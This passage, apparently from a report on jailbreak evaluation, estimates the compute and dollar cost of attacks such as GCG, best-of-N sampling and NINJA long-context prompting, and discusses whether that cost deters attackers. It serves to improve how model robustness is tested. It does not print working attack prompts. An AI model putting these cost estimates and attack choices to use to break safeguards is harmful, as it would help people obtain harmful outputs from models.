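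An early rise in success rate followed by slow growth doesn't prove that a ceiling exists. Suppose half the requests have a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have a 0.2% chance. An attack would succeed on 46% of requests within 10 attempts and 51% within 20, which looks like a plateau. Within 1,000 attempts, it would succeed on 93%, including most of the harder requests.

Repeated sampling often follows this slower pattern. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the attack's success rate follows a power law in the number of samples, so researchers can use a small test to forecast a larger one. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that success grew polynomially with the number of samples when attackers only repeated the request, and exponentially when they also injected adversarial text. Work done before sampling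 can therefore change both the success rate and how it grows with more samples.

The best attack also depends on the budget. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) studies NINJA, an attack that surrounds a harmful request with long harmless text. For a fixed number of tokens, an attacker can make many short attempts or a few long ones. Longer texts made each attempt more likely to succeed and became more advantageous as the budget grew. An evaluator with a small budget might therefore stop too early and also choose the wrong attack.

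### From FLOPs to GPU time

A modern data-centre GPU can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second on well-organised work. At that speed, the budgets in this section are short:

| Budget | FLOPs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GCG to 50% on Qwen2.5 7B | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 second |
| *Claudini*, 8-billion-parameter target | 10¹⁷ | 4 minutes |
| *Claudini*, 20-billion-parameter target | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 12 minutes |
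| Standard GCG run, 7 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 15 minutes |
| *Claudini*, 70-billion-parameter target | 10¹⁸ | 42 minutes |

Efficient software can reach such speeds. With the help of caching, GCG runs at the 1.3 seconds per iteration reported earlier for Llama 3 8B, so 500 iterations take about 11 minutes.

Less efficient software takes much longer. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed up to 10 GPU-hours to run ten GCG steps on 200 requests, or about three minutes per request. Their formula gives at most about 2,000 TFLOPs for ten steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the GPU averaged no more than 11 TFLOPs per second, under 3% of the speed assumed here. Their GPU was slower, but most of the gap probably comes from running small batches and generating replies one token at a time.

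The attack also needs enough memory for the 70-billion-parameter model's 140 GB of weights and about 2 GB of activations for a 100-token text, which together fit on two 80 GB GPUs. If each GPU holds half the layers and sits idle while the other runs, the 10¹⁸ FLOPs still take 42 minutes but occupy both GPUs, for a total of 84 GPU-minutes. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the attack costs about $4. Splitting the candidates into micro-batches would let both GPUs run at once and could nearly halve the cost.

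### Deterrent or delay

Ehghaghi and colleagues see the expense of an attack as a real form of protection. Attackers have limited budgets and want a return on their spending, so a defence can work by making attacks unprofitable. The argument is most convincing for large-scale, low-value abuse. A million different successes, at 15 minutes of GPU time each, would take 250,000 GPU-hours.

The attacks measured so far take so little compute that the expense would deter almost nobody seeking a single valuable success. At $3 per GPU-hour, an attack would have to take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs to cost $10,000, around 5,000 times the largest budget in the table. Running a larger model would be a poor way to raise the cost that far, because even if GCG's compute kept growing in proportion to model size, the developer's cost for every ordinary reply would grow by the same factor.

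Attackers can also choose a method that takes less compute. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts the FLOPs of every model an attack uses, but notes that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero. Someone had to find those prompts, but later attackers can reuse them without repeating that work.

The other view is that the compute an attack needs is only a temporary obstacle. Hardware gets cheaper, software gets faster, and better algorithms find successful attack texts with the same number of FLOPs. An evaluation that uses too little compute therefore makes a model look safer than it will be when attackers can use more. Evaluations of diffusion purification had this problem when they avoided the exact gradient. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues that adapted its attacks to 12 published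 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

To estimate how much compute an attack needs today, an evaluator should run the least demanding methods available and report the compute used per success. To find out whether a model will stay safe, the evaluator should use much more compute than a likely attacker has now and check whether the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out. Ten steps of GCG are far too few for this second test, though they can contribute to the first estimate.
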